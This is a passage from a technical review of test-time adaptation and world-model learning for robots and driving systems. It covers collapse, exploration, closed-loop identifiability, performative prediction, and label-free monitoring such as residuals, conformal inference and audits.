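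Resets can fail for the same reason, since they return the model to the same original parameters. With a vision transformer on the hardest level of CCC, every reset method that *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* tested did worse than ROID, an adaptation method without resets. Adding adaptive resets to ROID reduced its accuracy from 24.0% to 16.0%. But when Lim and colleagues tested the same combination on the same type of network, accuracy rose from 14.3% to 28.1%. The two studies used different copies of the test data, and ROID's accuracy in Lim and colleagues' test varied widely between versions of the stream. A poor original model can't fully explain why resets failed, because adaptive resets helped a different network whose original accuracy was much lower.

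Filtering by confidence discards the unfamiliar examples the model could learn most from and keeps its confident errors. Doak and colleagues note that a classifier may be very confident about a point far from its decision boundary, even if it had no training data there. A jump of 2 in the mud example would create this kind of error. In Amar and Lindenbaum's experiments, EATA's filters were active in all four runs that collapsed.

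Slower learning limits the damage from each wrong label, but the model may fall behind the environment. Suppose the software in the mud example moves the threshold only a tenth of the way to the new midpoint each time. If the brightness rises by 0.5 three times, the threshold is only 0.145 when mud reaches 0.5, and the model labels the mud passable, as it would if the brightness had risen all at once. Slowing the teacher may also only postpone collapse. Sójka and colleagues found that CoTTA with $\alpha = 0.9999$ did better than with a frozen teacher over 20 passes of ImageNet-C, but much worse when they extended the test to 100.

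Amar and Lindenbaum's remedy is to balance the classes among recent pseudo-labels. Suppose the model gives four patches probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 of being passable. The total is 3.2 for passable and 0.8 for impassable. Scaling both totals to 2 and then making each patch's probabilities add up to 1 again changes the passable probabilities to 0.69, 0.69, 0.50 and 0.27. The fourth patch, originally the least certain, is now probably impassable. Their system repeats this scaling five times over a window of about 1,000 predictions, or 4,000 with EATA.

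With this balancing, none of the eight fast EATA runs collapsed, and average error fell from 77% to 57%. Balancing is a disadvantage when the classes really are unbalanced. If all four patches are passable, for example, the balanced target for the last one is wrong. On a stream with only 50 of the 1,000 classes, EATA at a low learning rate reduced its error from 51.2% to 44.2% over five passes, but reached only 48.7% with balancing. Supplying the true class proportions removed this disadvantage, but a robot in the field would rarely have them.

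### Test-time adaptation of driving models

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* applies these ideas to networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Its method, P²-TTA, minimises the entropy of the network's perception outputs, such as detected objects. It also uses an outcome label, the difference between the car's current position and the network's earlier forecast of it. A slowly updated teacher limits how far the parameters can move at each step, and the system rejects any update that makes that earlier forecast worse.

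The main tests were open-loop, meaning that the adapted network's decisions did not affect later camera images. On nuScenes, the network processed recorded drives, and the experimenters restored its original parameters at the start of each scene. Across six driving networks under severe image noise, adaptation on average recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in predicted collisions. UniAD's collision rate, for example, was 0.29% with clean images, 0.95% with noise and 0.72% with noise after adaptation.

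On UniAD, the method's two signals worked better together than alone. With the safeguards in place, the outcome label alone recovered 20% of the lost path accuracy but slightly increased collisions. Entropy alone reversed 19% of the increase in collisions but recovered almost none of the path accuracy. Together they recovered 30% of the path accuracy and reversed 35% of the increase in collisions. Without the check that rejects updates, collisions were slightly more frequent than with no adaptation. Because of the resets between scenes, these results don't show whether the method would remain stable over the long streams on which image classifiers collapsed.

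On NAVSIM, a second benchmark, the network made one update and then planned a path, which a simulator carried out with traffic that didn't react. Adaptation recovered an average of 9% of the loss in the overall driving score. UniAD also drove in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator, where in one case another vehicle cut in while the camera images were corrupted. The unadapted network had a sideswipe collision, and the adapted one completed the route without a recorded collision. A single pair of runs can't establish how often adaptation prevents or causes crashes.

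## What goes wrong when the model chooses its own training data?

The estate robot's predictions determine where it drives, and therefore which outcome labels it collects. The next update learns from those labels and changes the predictions. The image classifiers that collapsed on long streams had no such loop, since they received the same photographs whatever they predicted. When a model influences its own data by steering a robot, some of its errors can survive even if every label is correct.

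### Two routes to the far fence

Suppose the robot can take two routes from the shed to the far fence. The gravel track takes 30 units of effort, and the model predicts this correctly. The meadow path usually takes 20, but after one wet crossing the model predicts 45. The planner therefore picks the gravel every day. The robot measures the predicted 30 units on each trip, so the prediction error is zero and the update never corrects the estimate for the meadow. After 1,000 trips, the robot has used about 10,000 more units of effort than it would have on the meadow path.

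Now suppose the meadow hides a bog that would trap the robot, and the model predicts a cost of 20 for the path across it. The planner chooses that path at once, so the error won't last, but the robot gets the accurate label only by getting stuck.

When the model overestimates the cost of crossing an area, the robot tends to avoid that area and so doesn't collect the data that would correct the error. It does collect such data where the model underestimates the cost, because it is more likely to go there. After months of operation, the remaining errors will therefore mostly be overestimates.

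### A model that predicts perfectly and controls badly

The same problem arises in control. Let $x$ be a machine's distance from its intended path and $u$ the steering correction. The true system is

$$x' = 1.2x + u,$$

where $x'$ is the distance one step later. Without correction, the distance grows by 20% per step. The current controller applies $u = -0.7x$, so $x' = 0.5x$ and the machine returns to its path.

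A learner now fits a model of the form $x' = ax + bu$ to the data. Because $u$ is always $-0.7x$, the data show only that $a - 0.7b = 0.5$, and infinitely many models satisfy this equation. The table gives four of them, each with the correction needed to return to the path in one step if that model were correct.

| $a$ | $b$ | Prediction under the current controller | Recommended correction | What would really happen |
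|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (true) | 1 (true) | $0.5x$ | $-1.2x$ | $0$ |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | $0.5x$ | $-1.7x$ | $-0.5x$ |
| 0.64 | 0.2 | $0.5x$ | $-3.2x$ | $-2x$ |
| 0.5 | 0 | $0.5x$ | None | $1.2x$ |

In the last model, steering has no effect. If corrections use energy, the best plan under this model is to switch the controller off. After ten steps without control, the machine would actually be 6.2 times as far from its path. The first of those steps would show that the model is wrong, but, as with the bog, the machine has to act on the error to discover it.

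The problem of the neglected meadow also occurs in control. Suppose random disturbances keep pushing the machine off course, and the cost per step is $x^2 + 1.79u^2$. The best controller is then $u = -0.7x$. But a learner that estimates $a = 2.09$ and $b = 1.99$ would choose $u = -0.9x$ and predict $x' = 0.3x$. The true system also gives $0.3x$ under that controller, so the data match the wrong model's prediction. The machine's average cost stays about 7.5% above the minimum for as long as it runs.

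Data gathered under one feedback controller may not reveal how the system would respond to another, a problem known as *closed-loop identifiability*. In *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, Borkar and Varaiya (1979) studied a learner that repeatedly picks the model that best explains its data and applies the controller prescribed for that model. They proved that, with a finite set of candidate models, the learner settles on one that matches the true system under the controller in use, though that model may be wrong about how the system would respond to other controllers.

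Mandl's earlier condition guarantees that the learner finds the true model, but it requires any two candidate models to make different predictions for every action. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this requirement fails even for a two-armed bandit, a choice between two options with unknown payoffs, like the robot's two routes.

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, explain why the surviving errors are pessimistic. Let $J(p, \pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ would earn if model $p$ were true. If the learner settles on model $p_\infty$ and policy $\pi_\infty$, while the true model is $p^\star$ and the best policy is $\pi^\star$, then

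$$J(p_\infty, \pi_\infty) = J(p^\star, \pi_\infty) \le J(p^\star, \pi^\star).$$

The equality holds because the model is accurate for its own policy. The best result possible under the model is therefore never better than the best result actually available, and may be worse.

### Varying the input

The usual remedy is to vary the input to help the machine learn. If the machine is at $x = 10$ and adds an extra push of 1 to its usual correction of $-7$, it moves to 6. The model without a steering effect predicts 5, so a single step is enough to show that this model is wrong.

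An input is *persistently exciting* if it keeps varying in enough independent ways for the data to tell the models apart. For this system, the test uses the matrix

$$M = \sum_t \begin{bmatrix} x_t^2 & x_t u_t \\ x_t u_t & u_t^2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Under $u = -0.7x$, every term in $M$ is a multiple of the same matrix, with entries 1, $-0.7$, $-0.7$ and 0.49. The determinant of $M$ is therefore zero, and the equations for $a$ and $b$ have no unique solution. Independent pushes make the determinant positive, and the estimates improve as long as the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ keeps growing. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) shows that, without such pushes, no fixed rule $u = Kx$ can identify both $a$ and $b$, however well it controls the machine.

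Each push worsens performance by moving the machine away from the best action. If the pushes have a typical size of $t^{-1/4}$ at step $t$, the performance losses from the pushes and from the remaining model error both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. The total loss over $T$ steps then grows as $\sqrt{T}$. When all of the dynamics are unknown, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

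Sometimes the machine doesn't need to learn everything. In *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) distinguish errors that are "invisible" under the best controller from errors that are "harmless" to it. If steering isn't penalized, the best controller in the example is $u = -1.2x$, which cancels the deviation completely. The machine can then learn only the ratio $a/b = 1.2$ from the data, but the controller needs nothing more. They prove that when every invisible error is harmless, a short exploration phase is enough, and the expected extra cost grows only as $(\log T)^2$.

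Data from small variations around the current behaviour may still provide little information about a very different plan. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory*, Anderson lists as one of the field's lessons that an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. A new controller that looks better under the model may therefore make the real system unstable. The estate robot's model may be accurate on the gravel where it was trained, but the robot may use it to plan a shortcut over ground where the model has never been tested.

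Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this by alternating between data collection and planning. In each round, they gather some data with the current policy and some from a separate exploration distribution, fit the model to all the data so far, and plan again. The policy data test the model where the latest plan leads, while the exploration data cover ground that the plan ignores, such as the meadow path. But somebody still has to choose an exploration distribution that covers the good routes without damaging the robot.

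### A controller that drifted until it failed

A learning controller can also appear to work well while its parameters move towards values at which it fails. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues simulated several established adaptive controllers. These controllers adjust their own parameters directly instead of fitting an environment model, but they have the same feedback loop, because the parameters influence the data that later change them.

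The simplest of these controllers computes its input as $u = k_y y + k_r r$, where $y$ is the measured output, $r$ is the commanded output, and $k_y$ and $k_r$ are the adjustable settings. It was designed for a machine with a single slow response. The simulated machine, like every real machine, also had a fast, well-damped response that the design left out.

In one simulation, the command stayed at 2 and a disturbance of $0.5\sin 8t$ affected the measured output. Without the disturbance, any pair of settings with $k_y + k_r = 0.5$ would hold the machine at 2, so the controller could learn almost nothing about the individual settings from the constant command. The update rule changes $k_y$ in proportion to the error times the measured output. The disturbance was present in both, and the square of a sine wave is never negative, so its contributions to $k_y$ accumulated in one direction.

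The output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but $k_y$ kept drifting until the controller became unstable. A standard stability calculation for this machine gives a limit of about $k_y = -17$, and $k_y$ started at $-0.65$. The disturbance could not have destabilised a linear controller with fixed, stable settings. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) likewise describe slow drift as a form of instability that feedback systems with fixed parameters do not have.

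A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving the disturbance quadruples that time. They concluded that the existing algorithms were unfit for practical use. Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control and discusses it as one of several failures that need explanations and remedies. A long period of steady performance is weak evidence that a controller's parameters are stable, though the counterexample doesn't show that every learning controller will drift.

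### Optimism as a remedy

Kumar and Becker proposed a remedy for pessimistic errors in 1982. As Mete and colleagues explain, the learner chooses the model $p$ that maximises

$$\alpha(t)\,V(p) + F_t(p).$$

Here $V(p)$ is the highest total reward that any policy could earn if $p$ were true, and $F_t(p)$ is the average log-probability that $p$ assigns to the transitions observed up to time $t$. The first term favours models that allow a high reward, and the second favours models that fit the data. The weight $\alpha(t)$ must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that $t\,\alpha(t)$ grows without limit. In the long run, the learner then rejects models that predict the observed transitions badly and uses optimism only to choose between models that fit about equally well.

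In the route example, the robot learns nothing about the meadow from thousands of gravel trips. The bias eventually outweighs the single wet crossing, so the robot tries the meadow again and measures a cost of 20. If the meadow's true cost had been 45, the robot would have returned to the gravel after repeated measurements.

Mete and colleagues added this kind of bias to DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined sequences. On a set of Atari games, the average score rose from 97% to 153% of the human reference. But on Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for difficult exploration, the system got the same score with and without the bias.

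*Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* brings optimism to test-time adaptation. Its method, OpTTA, addresses *objective mismatch*, which occurs when training rewards accurate predictions but the planner needs a model that leads to good actions. The simulated arm that pushed a weighted box had this problem, since a correction that removed most of its prediction error rarely led to success. OpTTA minimises

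$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OpTTA}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \alpha_k \mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} J\bigl(a^{(m)}, \theta\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is AdaJEPA's error on recent transitions. In the second term, $J$ is a cost instead of a reward. It is the predicted distance from the goal under the action sequence $a^{(m)}$. The $M = 200$ sequences are the candidates from the planner's last round of search. The update holds these actions fixed and changes the model parameters $\theta$ so that the model predicts the actions will get closer to the goal. The weight $\alpha_k$ starts at zero and increases with each replan until the two terms have roughly equal influence. With $\alpha_k = 0$ throughout, the method is AdaJEPA.

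The experiments covered 15 shifted settings with three pretrained world models: LeWM, temporal straightening and DINO-WM. In eight settings, only the predictor adapted. The other seven repeated these settings, except the DINO-WM one, with the encoder adapting too. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within 30 replans in the eight predictor-only settings.

| Task and change | World model | Frozen | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
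|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing, altered images | LeWM | 58.5 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| Block pushing, altered images | Temporal straightening | 47.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Block pushing, altered images | DINO-WM | 45.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Block pushing, new colours | Temporal straightening | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
| Block pushing, new shapes | Temporal straightening | 34.7 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Reaching, altered images | LeWM | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
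| Maze, new mass or damping | Temporal straightening | 85.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| TwoRoom navigation, altered images | LeWM | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |
| Average gain over frozen | | | 6.9 | 13.5 |

When the encoder also adapted, the average gains were 7.5 points for AdaJEPA and 13.5 for OpTTA. OpTTA beat AdaJEPA in 14 of the 15 settings.

The exception was TwoRoom with only the predictor adapting, where both methods did worse than the frozen model. They also did worse there when the encoder adapted, and even with unaltered images. AdaJEPA has no optimistic term, so optimism can't fully explain these results, and the cause is unknown.

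OpTTA's error on the transitions it carried out was not consistently lower than AdaJEPA's, so its advantage did not come from predicting its own experience better. On the reaching task, it was more accurate than AdaJEPA at predicting a successful path that the agent had never taken, but on block pushing the two were about equally accurate on such a path. When the optimistic term covered only the best candidate plan instead of all 200, OpTTA's success on a darkened reaching task fell from 75.3% to 65.3%, below AdaJEPA's 70.7%.

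### Optimism near a pond

Optimism sends the robot to places where it has little evidence, which is where a safety engineer would want it to be careful. However, one OpTTA experiment seems to count against caution. When the experimenters reversed the sign of the optimistic term and gave it a tenth of its usual strength, the success rate was lower than AdaJEPA's on both tasks they tried, at 32.7% compared with 44.7% on block pushing and 60.7% compared with 70.7% on reaching.

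But that experiment tested a different kind of caution. The reversed term made every candidate plan look worse at reaching the goal, whether or not the plan was dangerous. A cautious robot would instead give lower ratings only to the few plans that might end in a pond. The experiment's score also counted only solved tasks, so a bad attempt affected it no more than any other failure.

The value of trying an unknown route depends on how much damage a failure would do and how often the robot would use the route. Suppose crossing the gravel takes 30 units of effort, and an untried path has a 90% chance of taking 20 and a 10% chance of wrecking the robot, a loss equivalent to 10,000 units. The expected loss from trying the path is 1,000 units, and the expected saving is 9 per trip, so trying it is worthwhile on average only if the robot will make more than 111 trips. If the danger is to a person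 instead of the robot, no amount of saved effort justifies trying the path.

OpTTA makes no such calculation, because its planning cost contains only the distance to the goal. A robot could keep an optimistic estimate of effort and a cautious estimate of harm, and explore only where the estimated harm is acceptably low. It would then try the neglected meadow path if the model had overestimated the effort, but not if the model had overestimated the danger.

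Wild Visual Navigation's rule for unfamiliar ground has the same weakness. It treats both ponds and harmless snow as impassable, so the robot avoids the snow and can't learn on its own that it is safe. A person can correct this by inspecting the snow and driving the robot across.

The algorithm by Vignola and colleagues explores with a controller already known to keep the system stable. If a later estimate looks unusable or the state grows too large, the algorithm returns to that controller permanently. This fallback works because the known controller can bring their linear system back from a bad excursion, whereas a robot that has sunk into a bog has no controller that can get it out.

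### When other road users react

The meadow stays the same whether or not the robot predicts its cost correctly. Other drivers may behave differently because of what a car predicts, since its predictions affect how it drives. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. If parameters $\theta$ lead to the data distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, repeated retraining computes

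$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(\theta, z),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an example $z$. At a *stable point*, retraining on the data that the model has produced no longer changes the model.

Suppose a fleet of cars predicts that a share $\theta$ of drivers will yield when a car merges. A higher prediction makes the cars merge more assertively, so more drivers yield. If the true share is $0.2 + 0.5\theta$ and the first prediction is 0.8, then repeatedly retraining on the resulting data gives predictions of 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and so on, approaching a stable point at 0.4.

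Now suppose drivers react more strongly and the share is $1.5\theta - 0.2$, limited to between 0 and 1. A prediction of 0.4 still reproduces itself, but retraining moves nearby predictions away from it. A prediction of 0.5 rises to 1 in five rounds, and the cars force their way into every gap. A prediction of 0.3 falls to 0 in four rounds, and the cars wait for gaps that no driver has to make for them. Both final predictions are accurate.

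*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the general condition for repeated retraining to converge to a unique stable point:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can change for a given change in the parameters. The constant $\gamma$ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. For squared error in the merging example, $\gamma = \beta$, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. The first group of drivers has a sensitivity of 0.5 and the second has 1.5.

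The condition is hard to apply to a real car. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) requires convexity only in the predictions, but makes a stronger assumption about how the data respond to the model. Drivers may also react abruptly, braking hard only once a car's nose crosses the line. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can quickly become unstable when the data don't change continuously with the model.

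A stable prediction also isn't necessarily a good one. In the first merging example, the average squared error at the stable point is 0.24. Predicting that nobody will yield reduces it to 0.20, because the cars then merge so timidly that only 20% of drivers yield, which makes the drivers' behaviour more uniform. A fleet trained to minimise prediction error while accounting for its own influence would therefore learn to be timid. Neither error figure measures the number of collisions.

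Tests on recorded drives can't detect this feedback. The other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car predicts, so their sensitivity to its predictions is zero. The T4P and NAVSIM results share this limitation. Measuring the effect requires road users who respond to the car, either on the road or in a simulator whose drivers behave realistically.

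## Can the system tell that its model is wrong without labels?

Tests on recorded data can miss all of these failures, so an operator also needs a way to notice them while the robot is working. A monitor can check whether the inputs have changed, whether prediction error has risen, or whether the risk of harm has risen. On the estate, each of these can happen without the other two:

- Leaves fall on the gravel track. The photographs change, but the model still scores the track correctly and the robot can still cross it safely.
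- The robot starts to carry a toolbox. Every crossing now takes more effort than the model predicts, although the photographs look the same and the gravel is still safe.
- The landowner replaces the toolbox with a petrol can of the same weight. The photographs and prediction errors stay the same, but a fall that would have dented the toolbox could now start a fire.

Nothing in the robot's data would reveal the petrol can, so a person has to tell the system about it.

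### Tests for changed inputs

An input-shift test compares recent inputs with a reference set. For example, software could compare the colours in this week's photographs with those from the operator's first drive, and raise an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. The test needs neither labels nor outcomes. However, *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) points out that such tests do not use the model, so they raise many false alarms about harmless changes like those in the leaves.

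They also miss some harmful changes. Suppose the robot's tyres wear smooth, and it starts to slide on wet grass that it used to cross easily. The photographs still look the same, so a monitor that uses only photographs is no more likely to raise an alarm than on a normal day. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this limit in two domains. When only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, every label-free measure stayed exactly the same.

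*Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that unsupervised detectors assume the inputs and their relation to the outcomes often change together. This assumption is reasonable for rain, which darkens the grass and softens the ground, but not for tyre wear, which changes the relation without changing the inputs.

### Residuals and ensemble disagreement

A *residual* is the difference between a prediction and what the sensors later record. It requires an outcome but no human label, and it would reveal the worn tyres the first time the robot slid.

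*Ensemble disagreement* can be measured before the robot acts. Engineers train several models on the same data and check how much their predictions differ. The models tend to disagree more where they had less data, but they can also agree on a wrong answer.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car. They then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement was about the same inside and outside the zone and stayed below the alarm level until the car hit an obstacle. The residual rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. A third signal compared the system's safety estimate with a second estimate based partly on the next state. This signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because both estimates came from training on the same wrong model.

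Disagreement can also be too sensitive. In a simulated robot-arm task, it crossed the alarm level so often that the arm frequently stalled.

Ensemble disagreement can also miss errors in long predictions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of latent world model used in the Dreamer systems on four simulated control tasks, letting the model predict 50 steps ahead from its own earlier predictions. When the model started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions tended to drift back towards familiar states, where the ensemble's members agreed again even though the predictions no longer matched the real motion. The model could also overestimate the reward if those familiar states had high rewards. Disagreement was still informative about single steps, but it was a poor guide to whether a long plan would work.

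Residuals have the same limitations as the outcome labels they come from. They cover only the actions the robot took, they are available only after the event, and in a latent world model they can miss the encoder's errors.

### A robot that judges its own recovery

In March 2026, Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, used residuals to decide when a robot should retrain. Their system uses DreamerV3, whose policy learns mostly from imagined sequences. At each step, the world model predicts the next 15 observations and rewards, and the software later compares them with the real ones. For one measured quantity $x$, the residual is

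$$e_t = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} \lvert \hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i} \rvert .$$

The software averages this over all the measured quantities and computes a similar residual for the reward. It starts retraining if either residual moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean.

The system decides when to stop by checking whether the residuals, the reward and three of DreamerV3's training measures have settled. The three measures are the world model's error in predicting the next state, the error in estimating long-term reward, and how much the policy is still improving.

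| Robot | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker, ten runs | Half the gear ratio in one joint | Most measures close to normal within 10,000 steps (two minutes) |
| Simulated ANYmal quadruped, nine runs | One hind leg at a third of its speed | Stable walking after about 5,000 steps (four minutes) on average |
| Real 1:10 scale car | Move from simulation to a real track | Stable driving after about 10,000 steps (eight minutes), full reward after about 40,000 |
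| Same car | Socks on the rear wheels | Recovery in about 10,000 steps, with slower driving |

The trigger responded quickly to the large changes. But the socks hardly affected the average observation residual, even though the reward fell by about 20% and the car sometimes spun in corners. The error in the predicted turning speed rose sharply, but averaging probably hid the increase. If a robot measures 20 quantities with equal errors and one error triples, the average rises by only 10%.

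A rolling mean can also hide slow changes. Suppose the residual is normally 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and rises by 0.0001 per step. With a window of 1,000 steps, the mean is only about 0.05 behind the current value, so there is no alarm even though the residual doubles over 10,000 steps.

Judging recovery is harder, because retraining reduces some of the same errors the system uses to judge whether it has recovered. On ANYmal, the world model's error fell below its pre-damage level, although the leg was still slow. As with the neglected meadow path, a low residual doesn't show whether the model is accurate for actions the robot no longer tries. Domberg and Schildbach add that the policy may seem to have finished learning only because the world model can't yet represent harder situations.

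The reward is a partial outside check, since the car's reward depends on its real speed and on collisions. The measures also identified one ANYmal run that never settled, and the system abandoned that run. The experiments don't show whether the system would detect unsafe behavior if every measure had settled.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) give self-monitoring a firmer statistical basis in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*. Their monitor estimates an adapting image classifier's average error since deployment, using the classifier's uncertainty as a stand-in for its errors. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on that average exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. After each update to the classifier, the monitor resets the uncertainty threshold by testing the updated classifier on 1,000 labelled images from the original conditions.

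The monitor detected a collapsed model that gave every image the same class, probably because the old labelled images revealed the model's errors even when it was confident. The limit on false alarms depends on an assumption about how well uncertainty separates right from wrong predictions on the new data. This assumption held in nearly all the tests, but checking it requires labels from the new data.

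Averaging over the whole deployment also delays alarms. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 100 days and then jumps to 60%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the running average doesn't cross the limit until the twelfth day after the jump.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction adds a range to each prediction, based on the size of past errors. If the estate robot predicts that a patch will take 20 units of effort, and 90% of its past predictions were within 3 units, the range is 17 to 23. This works as long as future errors resemble past ones. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a method that adjusts the range as conditions change.

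Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, and let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the outcome at step $t$ falls outside the range and 0 otherwise. The method sets the range to cover a share $1 - \alpha_t$ of past errors and then applies the update

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the next range. Each hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss. A larger $\gamma$ makes the method respond faster, but the ranges then fluctuate more.

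Adding up the first $T$ updates gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

The left side can't grow without limit. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the range covers every possible outcome, so the next step is a hit and $\alpha_t$ rises. If it goes above 1, the range is empty, so the next step is a miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1 + \gamma$, which gives

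$$\left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha \right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.1, the right side is $0.91/(0.01\,T)$, or $91/T$. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of the target, which allows between 9 and 191 misses. After 10,000 steps, it is within 0.91 points, which allows between 909 and 1,091.

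This bound requires no assumptions about the environment or the quality of the model, so it shows little about either. A system with no model could meet the 10% target by giving an unlimited range nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time.

The guarantee covers only the average, so the errors can be concentrated in one dangerous place. Suppose 400 of the robot's 10,000 patches lie on a boggy bank, and the outcome falls outside the range on every one. If 600 of the other 9,600 outcomes also miss, the overall rate is exactly 10%. When the robot crosses the bank only occasionally, the hits between crossings narrow the range again. When the crossings are consecutive, it can still take twelve misses to bring $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to below zero, and the robot may sink before then.

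Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*. A classifier that has memorised 90% of the cases can reach 90% coverage while failing on all the others. They note that guaranteeing the same coverage for every possible input generally requires strong assumptions or uselessly large ranges. Their method uses a small labelled sample to train a second model that predicts where the first one fails, and widens the ranges there.

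The update rule also needs an outcome at every step. If the robot avoids the bank, the miss rate describes only the ground it crosses. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) replaces missing labels with pseudo-labels. The guarantee assumes a limit on how far the data shift, and in tests the method reduced the loss of coverage but gave larger prediction sets.

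*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), which itself deals with partial feedback, describes other extensions that strengthen the guarantee. These combine several values of $\gamma$, control coverage over every shorter stretch of time, or control it separately for chosen groups. A group guarantee would help with the boggy bank only if someone had defined the bank as a group and the robot collected outcomes there.

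Controlling the long-run average more tightly can also make individual ranges less reliable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) proved in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that this happens when the deviation from the target must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. With a fixed $\gamma$, the deviation shrinks as $1/T$, and the coverage keeps fluctuating even in a stable environment.

Cao and Bansal applied the adaptive rule to the residuals of their world model. A large residual widens the set of states that the system treats as possible, so the robot acts more cautiously. The method prevented many failures, but its formal guarantee is loose. With the settings for their real robot arm, there is at least a 75% chance that the share of steps on which the error exceeds the allowed radius is at most 45% plus a term that shrinks over time. The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the calibration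 runs, and the system's own interventions may make the new runs different.

### What a small labelled audit can show

An audit labels a random sample of the model's predictions. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

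If an audit finds no errors in 300 samples, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. If it finds one error, the same bound requires about 470 samples. Showing that errors are rarer than one in a million would take about three million samples without an error, which is about 8,300 hours of work at ten seconds per label.

The samples also have to be random. Three hundred consecutive camera images cover only 30 seconds, and samples from the robot's own crossings leave out the ground it avoids. Even a random sample gives little evidence about rare conditions. If one image in 1,000 shows fog, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none.

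Unlabelled data can make an audit more efficient. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to estimate the error rate on many unlabelled inputs, then corrects the estimate with a few true labels. Suppose the second model estimates an error rate of 4% on the unlabelled images. On 100 audited images, it reports five errors, but a person finds 12. Adding this 7% shortfall to the 4% gives a corrected estimate of 11%.

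In one of their tests, an image classifier's average error crossed the permitted limit at step 600. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step, their monitor raised an alarm at around step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the labels. The label-free monitor from Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the test, but they had designed its thresholds for models that adapt, and this classifier was frozen. The settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a stricter monitor would take longer to detect the excess error.

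### Performance by situation

An overall error rate can hide poor performance in rare conditions. In August 2026, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, proposed keeping a separate record for each situation, such as fog at dawn or dusk. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the estimated success rate in a situation is

$$\frac{r + 1}{r + s + 2}.$$

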